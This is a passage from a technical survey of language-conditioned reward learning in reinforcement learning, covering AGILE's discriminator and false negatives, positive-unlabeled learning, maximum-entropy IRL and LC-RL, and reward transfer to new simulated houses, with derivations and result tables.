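
### Human language and partial views

Neither GridLU task involves language as people use it. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) used a programmed reward to train agents to put objects on a bed or a tray in a simulated 3D room. Agents without pretrained language networks succeeded at least 97 percent of the time on template commands such as "Put a mug on the tray", but only 36 to 56 percent of the time on commands typed by people, where random placement would have scored 17 percent. The best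 agent used BERT, a language network pretrained on large amounts of text, and reached 70 percent on the typed commands. Human players scored only 69 percent, because some of the commands were ambiguous or wrong.

Unfamiliar wording could do more damage in AGILE, because the reward also depends on the instruction. If the discriminator connects a phrase with the wrong goal, the policy will learn to reach that goal.

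GridLU also shows the agent everything at once. A robot's camera might show the red circle but not the blue square, and then the image does not reveal whether one is above the other. Memory of earlier views can help. Żołna and colleagues gave their discriminator the whole trajectory because the final view cannot show whether an agent has obeyed "pick up a box in front of you", which depends on where the box was at the start.

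A full view can even hurt generalization. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, then told them to put the other seven there. The agents succeeded 40 percent of the time when they saw the whole grid from above, and 60 percent when they saw only the 5×5 area around them. In a 3D room, they succeeded 63 percent of the time. These agents also learned from a programmed reward, so the result is better evidence about how AGILE's policy might generalize than about its discriminator.

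Bahdanau and colleagues expected two further problems with first-person cameras. The expert's images may show the scene from a different perspective than the agent's, and the agent's body may appear in its images. If a person photographed the positive examples and a camera on a real robot recorded the negative ones, the discriminator could reach a low loss by recognizing which camera took each picture, without learning anything about the instruction.

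## 2018–2020: Where negative examples came from and how they mislead

AGILE's basic loss labels every state in the replay buffer as a failure. These labels are almost always right at the start of training, but later the agent completes most of its instructions, so the discriminator trains on correct states labelled as failures. Bahdanau and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the labels.

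### What an ideal discriminator outputs as the agent improves

For a single pair (c, s), let p_expert be its density in the expert data and p_agent its density in the buffer. The pair contributes

−p_expert log D − p_agent log(1 − D)

to the discriminator's loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_expert/D = p_agent/(1 − D), and therefore the ratio given earlier,

D* = p_expert / (p_expert + p_agent).

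*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced this kind of training for generating images and proved the general result. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) works through the calculus.

Suppose a share q of the buffer consists of goal states, and the agent's goal states have the same distribution as the expert's. Then p_agent = q · p_expert on every goal state, and D* = 1/(1 + q). If the agent visits some goal states at twice the expert's relative density, D* on those states is 1/(1 + 2q).

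| Share of goal states in the buffer, q | D*, same distribution | D*, twice the expert's density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

In the middle column, D* stays above AGILE's threshold of 0.5, so the agent keeps its reward, but at q = 0.9 D* is so close to the threshold that a small error in the network could push it below. In the right-hand column, the agent loses its reward once q exceeds 0.5, even with a perfect discriminator.

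q can easily be high because it is a fraction of states rather than episodes. If an agent reaches the goal at step 10 of a 30-step episode and stays there, 21 of the 30 states are at the goal, so q is 0.7.

The agent is also likely to visit goal states unevenly. In GridLU-Arrangements, the agent's cursor may be in any of the 25 cells when the shape is complete. If the expert images spread the cursor evenly over those cells, while the agent always stops on one of the shape's four blocks, then among goal states the agent's density on those four is 25/4, or about six, times the expert's. D* for those states would fall below 0.5 once goal states made up more than 16 percent of the buffer, and the agent would lose its reward for building a correct shape and leaving the cursor on it.

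This behavior is intended in GAIL, because withdrawing reward from states the agent visits too often pushes it back toward the expert's distribution. But any line of red blocks satisfies an instruction to build one, so there is no reason to penalize an agent for preferring some lines to others.

### AGILE's remedy: discard the highest-scoring states

Bahdanau and colleagues guess which states are successes and try to keep them out of the negative examples. They set the *anticipated negative rate*, ρ, to the share of the buffer they expect to be failures. AGILE ranks a sample from the buffer by the discriminator's output, discards the top fraction 1 − ρ, and uses the rest as negative examples.

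Half of a 256-pair batch is expert pairs, so AGILE needs 128 negative examples. With ρ = 25%, the definition in the text requires drawing 128/ρ = 512 pairs from the buffer and discarding the 384 with the highest scores. The paper's pseudocode instead draws 128/(1 − ρ), or about 171. Keeping a quarter of those would leave only 43, although the next line of the pseudocode gives the number remaining as 128.

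If the ranking is accurate, ρ = 25% keeps all goal states out of the negative examples as long as goal states make up no more than 75 percent of the buffer. The agent that finishes at step 10 is just under that limit. With ρ = 50%, AGILE would discard only 50 of every 70 goal states, and the other 20 would make up 40 percent of the negative examples.

A small ρ makes AGILE discard useful negative examples early in training. The buffer contains hardly any successes at that point, so most of the discarded states are near misses, which are the failures the discriminator could learn most from.

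The experiments on GridLU-Relations show both effects. With larger values of ρ, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. With ρ = 25%, its performance remained stable and ended highest. The discriminator's accuracy followed the same pattern, peaking at 99.5% with ρ = 25%. In preliminary experiments with ρ = 100%, which discards nothing, the discriminator could not learn the reward properly.

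False positives caused the late decline, contrary to what the derivation would suggest. They were common early in training and increased again later when ρ was too large, while false negatives stayed rare throughout. An ideal discriminator would not produce these false positives, since D* is zero wherever the expert never goes. One possible explanation is that a skilled agent rarely fails, so at large ρ most of the negative examples are goal states, which also appear among the positives. The network then has few examples of failure to learn from.

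The remedy also relies on the scores it is supposed to keep accurate. A goal state with a wrongly low score stays among the negative examples, and training lowers its score further. A failure with a wrongly high score is likely to be discarded, so training is unlikely to correct it.

### Measuring the damage

Żołna and colleagues tested how much harm the false labels do. Their agents worked in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent sees only the 7×7 cells in front of it. They used the simulator's true reward to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negative examples, a procedure they call oracle filtering. The policy still received only the discriminator's reward.

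For each level they first found how many demonstrations behavioral cloning needed to succeed more than 99 percent of the time, which was between 125,000 and 354,000. They then repeated the comparison with smaller sets. With 1/64 of the demonstrations, the success rates were:

| Level | Cloning | Plain GAIL | GAIL with oracle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 67.3% | 52.3% | 99.5% |
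| Pick up an object identified by its location | 65.2% | 60.4% | 98.2% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.8% | 26.9% | 66.7% |

Deleting the false negatives nearly doubled GAIL's success rate on the first level. With the full sets of demonstrations, plain GAIL reached 94.9 to 98.7 percent, much closer to the paper's 99 percent standard. These results fit Żołna and colleagues' explanation that once the agent succeeds regularly, the discriminator can tell its attempts from the expert's only by incidental features of the demonstrations. A small set of demonstrations is easier to memorize.

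On the third level, success with filtering reached only 97.4 percent even with every demonstration, so false negatives cannot be the only difficulty there. They also affect agents that learn a single instruction. When the only instruction was to go to a red ball, filtering raised the success rate with the smallest set from 78.5 to 99.7 percent.

Oracle filtering requires the reward function that the method is supposed to replace, so it is useful only for diagnosis. Żołna and colleagues' practical alternative pairs the agent's trajectories with the wrong instructions and adds a second discriminator to reject unfinished demonstrations. It exceeded 96 percent on all three levels with the same small sets.

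An earlier paper on robot arms, *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), reduced the number of successes in the buffer by ending episodes early when the agent was doing well. Using the true task reward to decide when to stop worked best, but that reward is unavailable in practice, so the usable version relies on the discriminator's predictions.

### Treating the agent's attempts as unlabeled

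The buffer contains an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. *Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning*, a branch of statistics, trains a classifier from known positives and such a mixture. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) applied it to imitation learning, using agents that each learned a single task without instructions.

Let η be the share of successes in the buffer. The average loss from calling every buffer state a failure has two parts:

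E_buffer[−log(1 − D)] = η E_success[−log(1 − D)] + (1 − η) E_failure[−log(1 − D)].

The expert's examples can stand in for the successes. Rearranging then gives the failure term without a single labelled failure, as E_buffer[−log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − D)]. The full loss, or risk, becomes

L = η E_expert[−log D] + E_buffer[−log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − D)].

The last term cancels the penalty that the middle term places on successes in the buffer.

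Minimizing this loss at each state gives D = η p_expert/p_agent, capped at 1. If η is correct and the agent's successes have the same distribution as the expert's, the ideal output on a goal state is 1, however skilled the agent becomes. On goal states that the agent visits at twice the expert's density, the output is 0.5 at every value of q. This is higher than the 0.36 in the first table but still too low to pass AGILE's threshold. PU learning corrects for the number of successes in the buffer but assumes that they resemble the expert's.

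A flexible network can also exploit the minus sign. Suppose that η = 0.5 and the network has memorized the expert's examples, giving each of them 0.999 and every buffer state 0.1. The last two terms then come to 0.11 − 3.45 = −3.34. They are supposed to estimate the loss on failures, which cannot be negative, and the network can push them lower still by raising 0.999 toward 1. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, solved this by replacing the two terms with

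max(0, E_buffer[−log(1 − D)] − η E_expert[−log(1 − D)]).

They trained networks to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. The original estimator did well on test images at first and then overfitted. The non-negative version ended with the lowest test error of the methods compared, including ordinary training with 100 positives and 50 negatives.

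Xu and Denil used the non-negative version, with a small tolerance for noise in small batches, on three simulated tasks. A two-legged figure had to walk, and a robot arm had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another. The discriminator received camera images. Walking and lifting had 50 demonstrations each, and stacking had 200. All methods trained the figure to walk almost as well as the expert. On lifting, the PU version learned faster than a heavily regularized GAIL and came close to expert performance. On stacking, it performed much better than GAIL but still fell short of the best possible result.

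They also ran both discriminators on expert demonstrations that neither had trained on. As the agent improved at lifting, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting its training demonstrations but accepted fewer and fewer of the new ones, which is direct evidence that it had memorized the training set. The PU discriminator accepted both sets throughout. It also did better when the distracting objects in the demonstrations had different shapes from those in the agent's environment, a difference that would let a discriminator identify the expert's images from those shapes alone.

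The method's weak point is η, the assumed share of successes in the agent's unlabeled experience. Xu and Denil fixed it at 0.5, though they acknowledged that the true share rises as the agent learns. In their lifting experiments, the discriminator rejected nearly everything when η was low and accepted nearly everything when it was high. AGILE's 1 − ρ is a guess at the same share, so both methods need someone to tune a fixed value in advance for a quantity that changes during training.

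Instructions would make this harder. An agent may succeed at "go to the red ball" while failing at "put the green ball next to the red key", so no single value of η can be right for both. Based on the lifting results, the discriminator would tend to reject successes on the easy instruction and accept failures on the hard one.

A fixed η makes more sense when the unlabeled data do not change. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) uses the same kind of loss to learn a reward from stored recordings, again with η = 0.5. PU methods remain in use. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) applies the non-negative loss to agents that pursue many goals, and *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) extends it to data where one class is much rarer than the other.

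### Negative examples from the start of a demonstration

In *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations*, Tung, Harley and colleagues (2018) took all their negative examples from human demonstrations rather than the agent's attempts. They recorded people wearing a camera and microphone who described their actions as they moved household objects. Speech recognition turned the narration into text, and each change of sentence marked the start of a new demonstration. The last few frames of a demonstration served as positive examples of its sentence, and the first few as negatives.

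Williams and colleagues used the state before a task in much the same way that year, but with predicates instead of video. Frames from before the task are attractive as negatives because they show the same objects as the frames from after it. If a person moves an orange into a bowl, both objects are visible before and after, so a network has to use their positions, rather than their presence, to separate the frames. Negative examples that differ from the positives only in what matters for the task are called *hard negatives*.

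The reward model first finds the two objects with detectors pretrained on large image collections. A second network then receives the sentence and the position and size of each object's bounding box, and outputs a score S. Training minimizes

Σ max(0, S(early frame) − S(late frame))

over all pairs of early and late frames, which penalizes any early frame that outscores a late one. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which contradicts its own description.) A learned threshold turns the score into a reward of 0 or 1. Because the second network receives only boxes, it cannot use lighting or the demonstrator's hands as a shortcut.

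Tung and colleagues tested the model on computer-generated images of four relations, with 50 correct and 50 incorrect images for each:

| Training | In | Behind | Left | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on photographs | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Further training with random negatives | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Further training with hard negatives | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

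The hard negatives came from only 14 demonstrations. The gain is large, but the comparison changed both the type of negative and its source, because the random negatives came from a collection of photographs and the hard ones from the videos. Some of the improvement may come from the videos themselves, which show the same two objects in several arrangements.

The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to put objects into containers. A policy that received the objects' positions succeeded in 88 percent of trials with the learned reward and 96 percent with a programmed one. With unfamiliar objects, the rates were 50 and 78 percent. When the arm needed more than two moves, a reward of 0 or 1 was not enough to train it, even if the reward was always correct, so the team added a reward for getting closer to a target position. They found the target by placing 3D models of the objects at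 random in the simulator and keeping the arrangement that the reward model scored highest.

Using early frames as negative examples avoids most false negatives, because the person has not yet done what the sentence describes, and these frames do not become less reliable as the agent improves. But they show only the situations in which people started. For example, no demonstration would begin with an orange balanced on the rim of the bowl, where a robot in training may leave it.

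## 2019: Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with language

The neural reward models of 2018 are classifiers, so training them requires examples labelled as failures, and some of those labels are wrong. Fu and colleagues first presented language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL) at a 2018 workshop and published it in full in 2019. LC-RL needs no failure labels because it uses maximum-entropy IRL, which compares the demonstrations with the behavior that the current reward would produce.

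### From returns to probabilities

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method to learn how taxi drivers choose their routes. They had location records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Real drivers don't always take the best route, so a model that allows only optimal behavior cannot explain such data. The maximum-entropy model instead gives every possible trajectory τ some probability:

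p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ_τ′ exp(r(τ′)).

Here r(τ) is the trajectory's return, and Z is the sum of exp(r) over all the trajectories that the environment allows, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and a trajectory whose return is 1 higher than another's is e (about 2.7) times as probable. The method is called maximum-entropy because, of all the distributions that match the drivers' average behavior, it uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences that the data do not require.

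The maximum-entropy model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, which avoids a flaw in models that score one action at a time, such as the one in the 2012 Cleanup World system. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. A driver who picks evenly at each fork takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

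IRL runs this model in reverse. It looks for the reward weights θ that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. For one demonstration,

log p_θ(τ) = r_θ(τ) − log Z_θ.

A change in θ can increase this quantity by raising the demonstration's return or by lowering the returns of other trajectories, which reduces Z. The gradient of the second term is

∇ log Z_θ = (1/Z_θ) Σ_τ′ exp(r_θ(τ′)) ∇r_θ(τ′) = Σ_τ′ p_θ(τ′) ∇r_θ(τ′),

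which is the average of ∇r_θ over the trajectories that the model itself predicts. A return is a sum over steps, so collecting the terms for each state and action gives the gradient of the average log-probability, L:

∇L = Σ_{s,a} [ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)] ∇r_θ(s, a).

The first quantity in the brackets, ρ_D(s, a), is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The second, ρ_θ(s, a), is the same count for the policy that is optimal under the current reward. "Optimal" here means that the policy maximizes its return plus its entropy, so it spreads its choices over good actions instead of always taking the best one.

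The formula for p(τ) assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that simply multiplying in the probabilities of chance events makes the model favor risky shortcuts, because a lucky outcome has a high return. LC-RL uses the causal version, in which the policy's choice of action cannot depend on how later chance events turn out. The gradient has the same form, and the two versions are equivalent when the environment is deterministic.

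### Three rooms and an expert who picks the kitchen

Suppose a robot in a hall can go through one of three doors, and the run ends in the room it enters. The instruction is "go to the kitchen", and the expert always does so. At first all three rooms have a reward of 0. Each then contributes exp(0) = 1 to Z, so Z = 3 and the model gives each room a probability of 1/3. If the reward for each room is a separate adjustable number, the gradient is the difference between the expert's visits and the predicted ones:

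| | Kitchen | Bathroom | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's visits | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted visits | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Gradient | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The bathroom's reward falls because the model predicts visits there that the expert never makes. These predictions serve as negative examples, without anyone labelling the bathroom as a failure. They also rule out the constant reward as a solution, since it gives the expert's choice a probability of only 1/3 and any reward that favors the kitchen gives that choice a higher probability.

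After one step of size 1, the reward is 0.67 for the kitchen and −0.33 for each of the other two rooms, and the predicted probability of the kitchen rises to 0.58. The next gradient is smaller, at +0.42 for the kitchen and −0.21 for each of the other rooms.

The formula also subtracts predicted visits that are successes, but these cancel against the expert's visits, unlike the false negatives in AGILE's buffer. If the expert went to the kitchen eight times out of ten and to each of the other two rooms once, the updates would stop when the kitchen's reward was ln 8, or about 2.1, above the others, because the prediction would then match the expert exactly.

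The expert's and the model's visits to goal states cancel in the gradient only if both distribute their successes across those states in the same way. In a house with two kitchens, if every demonstration ended in the first, the gradient would lower the reward for the second just as it does for the bathroom. AGILE has the same problem with goal states that the agent visits more often than the expert does.

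### One reward for many houses

Ziebart and colleagues modeled the reward as a weighted sum of 22 hand-chosen features of a route, such as its miles of interstate and its number of hard left turns. The gradient for each weight is the difference between the drivers' average count of that feature and the model's. When the counts match, the model's average reward equals the drivers', whatever weights the drivers really had. On held-out trips, the fitted model's most likely routes matched the drivers' routes for 79 percent of the distance, compared with 72 percent for a model that always chose the fastest route.

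Image-based rewards need a more flexible function than a weighted sum. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the sum with a neural network. The algorithm uses the difference in visits at each state as an error signal and backpropagates it to adjust the network's weights. Gleave and Toyer point out that the original argument from matched features doesn't apply to neural-network rewards, though the method still appears to work well in practice.

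LC-RL adds the instruction as an input and trains a single network on many houses. It maximizes

E_ξ E_τ [log p_θ(τ | c_ξ)],

where ξ is a task, c_ξ is its instruction, and the inner average runs over that task's demonstrations. Each task has its own floor plan, dynamics and value of Z. The tasks share only the format of the observations, the four actions and the reward network.

For one task, the gradient is

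Σ_{s,a} [ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)] ∇r_θ(o(s), a, c),

where o(s) is what the robot observes in state s. The algorithm counts visits by state, which requires a map of the house, but the network receives only the observation and the instruction. If two houses have their stoves in different places, demonstrations of "go to the kitchen" in both will adjust the same weights, provided that the views look alike.

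Training on many instructions also teaches the network to use them. Fu and colleagues had 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts, or about 19 per layout. A view of the kitchen might be the goal of one task and a predicted mistake in another. A network that ignored the instruction would receive opposite corrections for the same view, so it can fit both tasks only by making the reward depend on the instruction. AGILE can learn from these mistakes only after the agent makes them, whereas LC-RL calculates how likely they are.

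### The training loop

LC-RL starts with a randomly initialized reward network and repeats five steps:

1. Pick a task, with its instruction and demonstrations.
2. Calculate the current reward for every state and action in that house.
3. Find the optimal policy for that reward by *Q-iteration*, a form of dynamic programming that works backward from later decisions to earlier ones.
4. Follow this policy forward from the starting state, using the known dynamics, to find how often it visits each state and takes each action.
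5. Subtract those visits from the demonstrations' visits and update the network with the gradient above.

Gleave and Toyer derive the equations for the third step in their maximum-entropy form:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Ordinary planning sets V(s) to the largest Q(s, a), while the logarithm here gives every action some weight. In the hall with three equally rewarded rooms, each Q is 0, so V = log 3 and each door has probability exp(−log 3) = 1/3, as before.

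Dynamic programming makes the sum over trajectories manageable. Fu and colleagues allow 30 steps per task, and with four actions there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible action sequences. But a house with 200 open floor tiles would have only 800 states, since the robot can face four ways on each tile. Working backward through 30 steps then takes 800 × 4 × 30 = 96,000 evaluations of Q.

The slowest part was running the reward network for every state and action. Moving a cup from the kitchen to the bathroom creates new states but does not change the view in the living room. Fu and colleagues therefore stored the results for repeated views, which made this part 10 to 100 times faster.

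### Why training uses exact planning

Maximum-entropy IRL normally trains a policy in an inner loop, as *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) still describes, and training on many houses multiplies the computation required. If the inner policy fails to find the high rewards, the states it visits no longer show what behavior the reward would produce, and the gradient adjusts the reward wrongly. Fu and colleagues chose exact planning to study how the reward function learns language without these difficulties.

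Sampling is the usual alternative when a house is too large to solve or its dynamics are unknown. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, describe a method that draws trajectories from a policy with probabilities q(τ) and estimates Z as the average of exp(r(τ))/q(τ). In the hall, a policy that picks the kitchen half the time and each other room a quarter of the time gives the right answer on average:

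0.5 × (1/0.5) + 0.25 × (1/0.25) + 0.25 × (1/0.25) = 3.

If the policy never opens the bedroom door, the estimate is too low and the bedroom is missing from the negative examples, so training does not push its reward down. Exact planning avoids this problem because it covers every state the robot could reach.

Finn and colleagues also proved that this sampling method is equivalent to training a discriminator of a particular form,

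D(τ) = p_θ(τ) / (p_θ(τ) + q(τ)),

to separate the demonstrations from the policy's samples. The policy's behavior is therefore a set of negative examples in the literal sense. The difference from AGILE is that the formula includes q explicitly. D still changes as the policy improves, but the ideal p_θ inside it is always the expert's distribution, so the reward does not have to change with the agent's skill. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, keep LC-RL's objective and estimate Z by sampling.

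The third and fourth steps of the training loop use the dynamics, but the reward network does not, so after training it can score a robot's views in an unmapped house. Fu and colleagues compare this to training a robot in a laboratory and then using the reward elsewhere. The robot still has to find the places that score highly, which proved hard without a map. In new houses, it succeeded 36 percent of the time with exact planning but 8 percent with ordinary trial and error.

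### The reward network

The network processes the instruction and the robot's surroundings separately, then combines them. An LSTM turns the instruction into a list of 32 numbers called e_language.

The robot's observation consists of four images, facing north, south, east and west. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 24 high, and each pixel has one of 61 labels for the kind of thing it shows, instead of a color. The same convolutional network processes all four images. Its last operation, *global pooling*, keeps only the strongest response of each of its 32 filters, wherever in the image it occurs. Adding the results for the four images gives a second list of 32 numbers, e_image.

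The reward is then

r = FC(e_image ⊙ e_language),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and FC is a small fully connected network that outputs one number. Suppose the seventh filter responds to bowls and the twelfth to beds. For "go to the fruit bowl", the LSTM could output a large seventh number and a twelfth number near zero. The product would keep the evidence of a bowl and remove the evidence of a bed.

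Fu and colleagues compared three ways to summarize the images and three ways to combine the summary with the instruction. The table gives the success rates, in percent, on new tasks in the training houses, averaged over three training runs:

| Image summary | Multiply | Add | Concatenate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global pooling | 49.7 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| FiLM | 43.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Fully connected layer | 38.4 | 39.1 | 35.2 |

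Global pooling beat the fully connected layer by 6 to 13 points, probably because a fully connected layer has separate weights for each image position and so has to learn about a bowl on the left and a bowl on the right separately. How the network combined the two lists mattered less when it used global pooling. Increasing the image size to 64 by 64 pixels raised the score only from 49.7 to 51.1, so Fu and colleagues kept the smaller images to save computation.

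Pooling also discards information that the reward may depend on. A bowl across the room and a bowl within reach can both activate a bowl filter, so the network has to infer distance from cues such as the bowl's size in pixels. It also has no memory and no input showing whether the robot is holding something. For "move the pan to the living room", it must determine from the current views alone whether the robot has put the pan down.

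### What LC-RL takes for granted

Training needs a complete map of each house, divided into tiles, and the dynamics of every action. Fu and colleagues argue that this is realistic for many indoor robots, whose training environments people can map in advance. They kept the planning problem small by allowing only one movable object per task. The object can be in either of two places or carried by the robot, so moving tasks have three times as many states as navigation tasks.

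The pixel labels come from the simulator, so the network does not have to recognize objects by their appearance. A bed in a new house has the same label as every bed in training. The network must still learn which labels matter for an instruction and what the view looks like on arrival. This approach needs much less hand-written structure than the predicates of 2012–2018, but it relies on the simulator to identify every object correctly. A robot with an ordinary camera would need another network to produce the labels, and that network's errors would affect the reward.

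The instructions come from a fixed grammar with two forms, "go to X" and "move X to Y". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) found that most work in the area used synthetic language like this, because it is easy to produce and makes the problem easier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2021) identifies LC-RL's template grammar and known dynamics as limitations and replaces both.

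The demonstrations are synthetic as well. Fu and colleagues programmed a reward of 10 for completing each task, computed the optimal policy for it, and sampled ten demonstrations per task from that policy. LC-RL never receives the programmed reward, but the experiment needed it to produce the demonstrations. The demonstrations also fit the assumptions of IRL unusually well, because they come from an agent that was maximizing a reward. People have habits and make mistakes that the maximum-entropy model may not describe, so ten human demonstrations could teach the network less than ten computed ones.

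## 2018–2019: Tests of reward transfer to changed and new environments

*Re-optimization* means training or planning a new policy on a reward that is already learned and fixed, usually in a new environment. Bahdanau and colleagues tested AGILE this way by changing the physics of its grid world, and Fu and colleagues tested LC-RL by moving their agent into houses not used in training.

### Red squares that no longer move

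Bahdanau and colleagues trained AGILE on GridLU-Relations and then made every red square immovable. Given the instruction "put a red square above a blue circle", the agent could originally move the square to the cell above the circle or the circle to the cell below the square. After the change, only moving the circle works. The finished arrangement looks the same, so a correct discriminator stays correct, but a policy that tends to pick up red squares will fail.

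Success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98 to 52 percent. The researchers then trained the policy further in the changed world, using the frozen discriminator as its reward, and success rose to 69.3 percent. They concluded that knowing what an instruction asks for generalizes better than knowing how to carry it out.

The frozen discriminator clearly still gave a useful reward, but it is harder to say how useful, because the experiment gives no maximum achievable score to compare with 69.3 percent. Bahdanau and colleagues say that almost all the instructions were still possible. But GridLU places its blocks at random on a 5×5 grid, so about one red square in five starts in the bottom row, where nothing can go below it. The other directions have the same problem at the other walls. If the test followed the usual placement rule, even a perfect agent would have scored only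 a little over 80 percent, and the policy would have regained more than half of the performance it could regain.

GridLU-Relations has a programmed reward, and fine-tuning a second agent on it would have settled this. Comparing the discriminator with that reward would also have directly measured the discriminator's accuracy in the changed world. Nobody trained a new policy from scratch on the frozen discriminator, so the test shows that the reward can correct a trained agent but not that it can train a new one. There was also no cloned policy for comparison. The agent trained on the test episodes themselves, so 69.3 percent is its score on problems it had already attempted.

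### New tasks and new houses

Fu and colleagues ran a larger test with several baselines. They split their 1,413 tasks into 1,004 for training, 236 new tasks in the training houses, and 173 tasks in new houses. The new tasks combined familiar objects and places in new ways. For example, an agent that had practiced moving a cup to the bed and a pan to the bathroom might have to move the cup to the bathroom. The dataset has only 14 objects, so the new houses had different rooms but familiar objects.

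They compared LC-RL with four other methods:

- **Cloning** trained a policy to reproduce the optimal policy's exact action probabilities. Its network was the same as the reward network, with two more inputs: the direction the agent faced and whether it was holding the object.
- **AGILE** used ordinary reinforcement learning to train its policy, and an anticipated negative rate of 25 percent.
- **GAIL with exact planning** trained a discriminator against a policy computed by dynamic programming, which removed the difficulties of trial and error.
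- **True-reward regression** trained a network to predict the programmed reward. This is impossible when no such reward exists, so it served as an upper bound.

For every method except cloning, an exact planner with full knowledge of the house then computed the best policy for the learned reward. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks | New houses |
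|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| GAIL with exact planning | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| True-reward regression | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

In new houses, LC-RL succeeded more than four times as often as cloning and kept 54 percent of its training score, compared with 21 percent for cloning.

Even a network trained on the true reward (last row) failed on 34 percent of the tasks in new houses. Some of those tasks were ambiguous, since a house may have two beds and the agent could not ask which one the instruction meant. Having to infer the reward from demonstrations raised LC-RL's failure rate by another 29 percentage points.

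### Going somewhere and moving something

The totals combine "go to X" with "move X to Y", and the two kinds of task give different pictures:

| Method | Training: go | Training: move | New tasks: go | New tasks: move | New houses: go | New houses: move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 61.6 | 20.7 | 29.4 | 10.1 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| AGILE | 40.9 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 30.6 | 0.0 |
| GAIL with exact planning | 73.5 | 59.4 | 50.4 | 49.1 | 35.4 | 23.5 |
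| LC-RL | 69.7 | 63.8 | 47.8 | 56.7 | 39.4 | 32.1 |
| True-reward regression | 85.0 | 87.0 | 67.0 | 82.5 | 62.3 | 70.6 |

Cloning never completed a moving task in a new house. AGILE never completed one anywhere.

Apart from confusion between objects or places, the most common error in the learned reward functions was rewarding the agent for carrying an object to its destination without putting it down. An agent told to take the fruit bowl to the bathroom could get the reward by standing in the bathroom holding the bowl. This error is understandable because the reward network has no input showing whether the agent is holding anything.

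Fu and colleagues write that this error made scores on moving tasks much lower than on navigation. Their results only partly support this. LC-RL scored lower on moving than on navigation in the training set and in new houses, but higher on new tasks, at 56.7 percent against 47.8 percent. True-reward regression scored higher on moving in all three sets. The error did occur, but moving tasks were not generally harder for a learned reward.

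### Re-optimization without a map

A robot in an unmapped house cannot plan exactly, so Fu and colleagues also used DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies on the learned rewards. DQN trains a network to estimate the return of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, except for occasional random actions to explore. The network's input was the agent's position, its direction and whether it was holding the object.

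| Reward | How the policy was found | Training tasks | New tasks | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL | Exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| LC-RL | DQN with shaping | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| LC-RL | DQN | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| True-reward regression | Exact planning | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| True-reward regression | DQN with shaping | 54.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 |
| True-reward regression | DQN | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

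With plain DQN, LC-RL loses its advantage over cloning. In new houses, LC-RL scored 8.0 percent and cloning scored 8.5 percent. In the training houses, cloning was far ahead, at 40.3 percent.

DQN did badly because an agent that starts by acting at random almost never completes one of these tasks, so it has almost no successes to learn from. It did just as badly in the houses where LC-RL had learned its reward, so transfer was not the cause. DQN did little better with the reward from regression.

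To get around this, Fu and colleagues added a *shaping* term to the reward for each step,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

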